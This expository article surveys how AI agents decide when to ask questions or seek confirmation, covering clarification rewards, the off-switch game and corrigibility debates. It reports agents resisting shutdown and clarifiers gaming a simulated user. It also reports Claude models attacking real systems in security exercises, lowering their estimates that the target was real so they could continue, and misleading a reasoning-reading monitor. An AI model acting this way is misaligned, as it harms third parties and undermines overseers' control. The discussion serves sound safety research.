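Even with the full reward, the agent asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions, although the researchers wanted it to ask as few as possible. The sizes of the rewards and penalties may explain this. A surplus question subtracts 0.06, including the penalty for taking an action, and roughly another 0.1 by delaying later rewards. Completing the task earns 10, so a surplus question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about 2 percentage points. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained agents that could ask up to four extra questions without a penalty, and these succeeded more often.

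### Rewarding information about the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded information gain directly. They worked with τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent uses a company's software to help a customer. They added a second, smaller model, the clarifier, which can ask the customer a question after each of the agent's tool calls.

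During training, the program knows the customer's full goal, such as exchanging a pair of sneakers and paying with a particular gift card. It measures how probable the clarifier finds the text of that goal before and after the exchange with the customer:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal after the exchange) − log P(goal before it)]

L is the length of the goal in tokens. In the sneaker example, the average log-probability starts at −3.26. Asking how the customer wants to pay gets the gift card number and raises the average to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange again instead lowers it from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Staying silent earns a reward of 0.

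A needless question can lower the reward, even though asking carries no explicit penalty, because the extra text affects the model's predictions. This loss is unrelated to how much the customer minds being asked.

The researchers trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on retail tasks and paired it with five different agents. They tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, a type it had not seen in training:

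| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 23.6% | 0 |
| Larger model without this training | 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained with the information reward | 24.2% | 29.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |

The average gain is 3.7 percentage points, but it gives the 50 airline tasks as much total weight as the 115 retail tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points, or roughly four more completed tasks out of 165 for each agent. The drop in questions is clearer. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the trained clarifier asked 0.7 questions per task, while the untrained one asked 2.7 and did equally well.

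Missing information was also a minor cause of failure for some of these agents. One based on Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of the tasks without a clarifier, 17.8% with the trained one, and 18% when the customer explained everything at the start, so better questions could hardly have improved its results further.

In Deng and colleagues' first experiments, the information reward led the clarifier to over-ask. The simulated customer would reveal the next part of its goal if asked whether it had anything to add, so the clarifier learned to ask this again and again. The researchers then instructed the simulated customer to answer vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all", which made specific questions more rewarding.

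### CIGAsk: removing the reply to see what it added

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) combine a reward for good questions with one for asking at the right time. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a fixed copy of the model to estimate the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed. The question's reward depends on the difference between the two log probabilities.

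CIGAsk's comparison measures information about the answer, whereas Deng's reward measures information about the user's goal. In the example with two jackets of the same size, learning which jacket the user meant would earn no reward under CIGAsk's comparison, because the answer is the same for both.

The comparison can reward a question only if the model asks one, so CIGAsk adds a bonus based on labels in the training data:

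| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also receives up to 1 for the accuracy of its final answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on about 15,000 questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. In a typical ambiguous case, the user asks for an amount without saying which of two years they mean. The table shows what happened on 1,952 test questions when the researchers removed parts of the reward:

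| Reward | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer and value of the reply | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

When only the final answer was rewarded, the model asked far too few questions, even though asking carried no penalty. It never asked before reinforcement learning began, so it had little chance to learn that asking helped. The bonus got it to ask, and the comparison improved its questions.

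The complete method still asks many needless questions. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, about 60% of the conversations in which the model asked a question began with a clear request. The needless questions may depend more on the model than the method, since a version based on Gemma 2 asked questions about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

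Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the model being trained estimated the probabilities itself, as Deng's clarifier does. Accuracy fell to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. They attribute this to a reward that shifts whenever the model changes. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Giving the model a price

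CIGAsk's bonus treats ambiguity as either present or absent, so it can't account for a user who is driving or hates to be interrupted. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states the penalty for asking a question in the prompt and varies it during training. The reward is the accuracy of the answer, from 0 to 100, minus a penalty of α for each question and β for each word of the assistant's final answer. A question that raises expected accuracy by 10 points is worth asking if α is 2, but not if it is 20.

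The assistant may answer directly, answer several interpretations at once, or ask one question. For each request and pair of penalties, the researchers sampled many conversations, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all possible meanings, and trained the model on good examples of that sequence. Averaging keeps a lucky guess from being mistaken for good judgment.

| Share of conversations with a question | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
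|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B after training | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking increased, although its instructions called for the opposite. The trained model also responded sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training, asking at rates between those for the nearest penalties it had seen.

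A model can have the right overall rate and still make the wrong choice in individual conversations. When the penalty rose from 0 to 20, the best action changed for some requests but not others. On general-knowledge questions, the trained model made 45% of the changes it should have made, and 49% of the changes it made were correct. On questions about financial documents, these figures were 62% and 58%.

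Someone still has to set the penalty for asking a question. The robotic wheelchair learned part of that penalty from each user's answers, whereas Berant and colleagues leave learning it from users' preferences or feedback to future work.

### New tasks and real people

Training a model to ask questions can lead it to ask them when they aren't needed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on tasks in which simulated users withheld some information, so the model had to ask follow-up questions. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers added penalties for needless follow-ups and for asking for clarification instead of answering, and the number of questions fell.

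CIGAsk showed the opposite tendency. On two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not trained on, it asked for clarification on roughly 5.6% and 9.4% of them, and its direct answers were as accurate as before. Li and colleagues describe this as conservative and targeted. But the second set was NQ Open, and Zhang and her coauthors report that annotators found about 56% of its questions ambiguous, so CIGAsk may be asking too rarely there.

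The tests of Ask-to-Act, the information reward and CIGAsk all used simulated users, and real people often answer less fully. Li and colleagues' test with a weaker simulated user gives some idea of the effect. When they replaced GPT-4o with a small model whose replies fit the user's meaning in only one of eight checked cases, CIGAsk asked questions on 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. Asking less is reasonable when answers are unreliable, but a model that learned this from a poor simulator would ask too little when a person is helpful.

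Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B to ask about missing details and tested it with people. For training, they removed between one and 15 details from detailed descriptions of photographs and had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description. The reward was the share of missing details the model recovered. With simulated users who answered every question, training raised this share from 28% to 78%.

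Then 76 participants used the assistant in 456 rounds. Each saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they wanted, up to 15. They answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one. The trained assistant's questions improved the image's similarity to the photograph about twice as much as the untrained one's, though both gains were small (0.016 and 0.0085 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). The gains may have been small partly because participants' first requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words.

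This is good evidence that learning what to ask can transfer from simulated users to people. It provides little evidence about when to ask, because both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them. When the trained assistants decided when to stop in simulations, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing detail. They had never practiced this decision, since the number of questions in training depended only on the task and the user's patience.

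Training an assistant with simulated users who might stop answering at any moment didn't help either. It recovered 66% of the details from such users, compared with 69% for an assistant trained with patient users. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop once they feel they have said enough, which their simulation didn't model.

The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, and people's answers about 17 words longer. Participants finished each round in 440 seconds instead of 534, but the average conversation grew from 195 to 267 words. A fixed penalty per question would reflect the drop from 4.9 questions to 2.8, but not the extra reading and writing each question required.

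## Asking before an action that cannot be undone

Before an action that cannot be undone, such as deleting a file that has no backup or sending a message to a thousand people, an agent often needs to ask only whether it should go ahead, and the person needs to be able to stop the action. Fetching the wrong jacket, by contrast, wastes only a little time, because the person can send the assistant back for the right one.

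### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice with a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, without consulting the person. It can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

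Suppose an action has the same odds and stakes as in the report files example without backups, so it is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −100 with probability 0.2. Acting at once then has an expected value of −12. If the robot waits, a well-informed person allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Without the person, the robot's best option is to stop, which is worth 0, so the person's decision adds 8.

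The 8 is the value of information from observing whether the person uses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit the robot would give up by stopping (here 8) and the expected harm it would risk by acting (here 20).

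| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Stopping | Waiting for a well-informed person | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −12 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain of its estimate gains nothing by waiting, because it already knows what the person will decide. At 0.99, it still gains a little. The game includes no penalty for taking the person's time. If asking for confirmation carried a penalty of 2, the robot in the second row should act without asking.

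Suppose the person sometimes makes the wrong decision, at rate e whether the action is good or bad. In the first row, waiting is then worth 8(1 − e) − 20e, which reaches 0 when e is about 0.29. If the person errs more often than that, the robot should switch itself off. In the second row, the robot should act without waiting once e exceeds about 0.09. In the third, any chance of a mistake makes waiting worse than acting. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

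The paper also models a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. If this person wrongly refuses the good action 27% of the time but almost never allows the bad one, waiting is worth about 5.8 in the first row. If the person instead errs 27% of the time in both directions, waiting is worth only 0.4.

In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem just by making a robot more uncertain.

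### When the robot's prior is wrong

The argument for waiting relies on the robot's own estimate of how likely the action is to be bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programming error has corrupted that estimate. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's goals from their behavior.)

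In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct and tells the robot what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it value the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both figures are above 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the average is negative no matter what the person does.

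An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys. The payoff is then 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the robot can avoid the places where the switch works.

Carey also considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when nothing is wrong. If it exactly matches what the robot expects to lose, the robot will avoid the switch for even a trivial advantage. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module whose code engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module.

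One possible safeguard is for the robot to test its model of the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot can serve an imperfect person better by inferring what they want than by following every order, but that it performs worse if its model of the person is wrong. In one of the paper's proposals, the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the person's orders. If the predictions are wrong, it keeps obeying. Carey replies that this check can fail. A robot that registers a good action and a bad one as the same action will predict the orders perfectly and then carry out the bad action.

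*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies instead that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. It argues that an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain is more useful than one that asks about everything, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. This is a fair defense of the method for everyday tasks, but it assumes the calibration that Carey's faulty robot lacks.

The same essay also shows that if the game lasts 100 rounds, a robot that receives a shutdown command may prefer to skip the round and propose something else, because shutting down would end its chance to be useful later. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down" removes this reason to disobey. The disobedient robots in the essay usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action that the person had just rejected.

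Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot able to learn about the person in other ways might disable its off switch, gather the information, and decide for itself. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others built on this possibility. Once the robot has learned all it can, it has no uncertainty left and no reason to defer. If its way of interpreting people is flawed, it will be certain of the wrong goal. Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replies that the robot would start with a weak prior, converge gradually, and in the end let people shut it off. That seems right if the robot's prior includes the person's true goals, but Carey objects that it may not.

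Even with a correct prior, a robot may do better not to defer to a person if it knows things the person doesn't. Suppose the robot is considering deleting a file and has seen a backup that the person hasn't. The person would refuse the deletion if asked, so the robot does better by deleting the file without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with private information sometimes does best to avoid shutdown, even when it is assisting a perfectly rational person. Limited communication can make the robot defer less, although it never lowers the expected payoff.

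Several researchers have therefore looked for designs in which accepting correction doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that already tries to serve the person, and proposes a way to add acceptance of correction to any goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a POMDP agent whose reward function wrongly assigns positive rewards to catastrophic states. Shutdown is worth 0, so this agent has a reason to resist it however well it updates its beliefs. The paper proposes ranking the agent's goals strictly, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh deference.

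### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can also decide when to ask without estimating how good each action is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the series.

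Small risks add up quickly under this measure. With a 0.1% risk per step, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. Ordinary learning algorithms are designed to bring the average loss per step down to 0, but here the total loss must approach 0. The agent never sees how risky an action was, so it can't learn from its mistakes and learns only from the mentor.

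Plaut and colleagues assume that when an agent copies what the mentor does in another situation, the loss in safety is at most proportional to the difference between the two situations. They prove that even under this assumption, in the worst case, an agent must keep asking the mentor at a rate that does not approach 0, or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. The mentor knows the right action in every section and never causes a catastrophe. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unknown, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. If each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000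 risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

The result is very different if the mentor follows a rule that the agent could learn in the ordinary way, such as "stop the machine above a certain temperature". The agent must know what family of rules to consider, and in some cases the situations mustn't cluster too tightly around the points where the rule is hardest to learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm then asks in two cases:

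- It asks at random with a fixed probability, and uses the answers to favor the candidate rules that match the mentor's behavior. This keeps the number of mistakes low.
- It asks when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor has chosen the action it is about to take. This limits the harm from each mistake.

As the series gets longer, the share of steps with a question and the total extra risk compared with the mentor both approach 0, but slowly. If n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation and T is the number of steps, the guaranteed question rate falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n + 2)). With one dimension, the series must be 64 times as long to halve the rate. Over a million steps, the random questions alone take up 10% of steps with one dimension and 72% with ten. The theorem shows that safe independence is possible in principle, but an agent with these settings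 would ask far too often for most users.

The guarantee also compares the agent with its mentor, so it means little if the mentor is careless. Someone also has to answer every question the agent asks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same principle to settings where an agent's actions can permanently change its surroundings. The agent acts in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

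### Models that mistook the internet for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts described a fictional target and stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An attack was harmless practice if the surroundings were simulated but harmed strangers if they were real.

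Claude Mythos 5 saw plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic later showed each result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

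The researchers also replayed the incident up to an early point and asked the model how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 2% or less and carried on.

Even a 5% chance that the system was real should have been enough to justify a check. Suppose that completing the exercise is worth 10 and attacking a real system is worth −100. At 5%, going ahead is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and a check that settled the matter would raise this to 9.5, so the check is worth 5. At 1% it is worth 1, and at 0.1% only 0.1. If the stakes are high enough, a rule based on the value of information can favor a check even when the estimated chance is low, but it can't show that the estimate is wrong. If the agent lowers its estimate whenever the truth would interrupt its task, it can follow the rule and still skip checks when they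 matter most.

A threshold also requires that an agent's actions depend on its stated beliefs. In one set of replays, just before the model committed to a harmful plan, Anthropic added evidence that the target was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Better calibration alone might not have prevented the harm.

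A test also doesn't help if the agent misreads the result. An internal research model deliberated at length and ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that the model was in a replica. It interpreted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that judged each piece of evidence in isolation did so for 66%. In replays of this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

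Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. A clarifying question could have settled this, but the models worked for 10 to 34 hours without human messages. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often.

Giving an agent a way to stop can help when nobody is available to answer its questions. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model ended the task in every replay within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. When the replay started later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time.

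Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a similar idea on 12 models in simulated tasks with software tools. Explicit instructions to quit when unsure raised safety by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, this precaution works only when the model notices that it should be unsure.

Anthropic did not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks that rewarded respecting boundaries, and another without them. Training also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because its staff found it more usable, and now considers removing the boundary tasks a mistake. It does not single out the penalty for questions as a cause. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5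 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Rules that always require confirmation

A fixed rule can require a person's approval for certain actions, no matter how confident the agent is. It might cover deleting files that have no backup, spending more than a set amount, or entering any system that isn't on an approved list. The rule about unapproved systems would have required Opus 4.7 to ask about the company, even though it was sure the company was part of the exercise.

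Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 irreversible actions, of which 980 are worth 10 each and 20 are worth −100 each. Each confirmation costs 1.

| Policy | Confirmations | Harmful actions carried out | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 20 | 7,800 |
| Ask when unsure, with good estimates | 100 | 0 | 9,700 |
| Ask when unsure, but miss half the harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 8,710 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 8,800 |
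| Always ask, but the person overlooks a tenth of the harmful actions | 1,000 | 2 | 8,600 |

If the agent's estimates are good, a fixed rule of always asking leads to 900 unnecessary confirmations. If the agent is confidently wrong about half the harmful actions, the rule does slightly better than the agent's own judgment, but it loses this advantage if the person starts approving requests without reading them. The case for the rule is much stronger when the harm is greater. If each harmful action scored −1,000, always asking would score 6,800 even with the inattentive person, while the agent that missed half the harmful actions would score −290.

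*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* illustrates the burden of frequent questions with a household robot that asks, before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate, whether it should shut down. The essay argues that people would find such a robot practically useless. It doesn't measure this, but experienced Claude Code users tend to let the agent act without approving each step, which suggests that people do tire of confirmations. A rule that requires asking is therefore easier to tolerate if it covers only a few kinds of action. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human oversight as a limited resource and studies when to use it, without requiring the agent to be uncertain about the person's preferences.

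A written instruction may be too weak to enforce such a rule. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Much like Carey's shutdown module, a separate program that blocks the action until somebody approves it doesn't depend on the model's attention.

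Claude Code's auto mode is a partial example. A separate classifier blocks proposed actions that look dangerous, and the user gets a request for approval after three blocks in a row. The classifier was not running during the exercises, where it would have flagged too much legitimate work. Anthropic estimates that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise.

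The person or program that approves an action also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When it could see only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. A confirmation request that repeats the agent's mistaken belief could mislead a person in the same way, so the request should show the exact action and the system it would affect.
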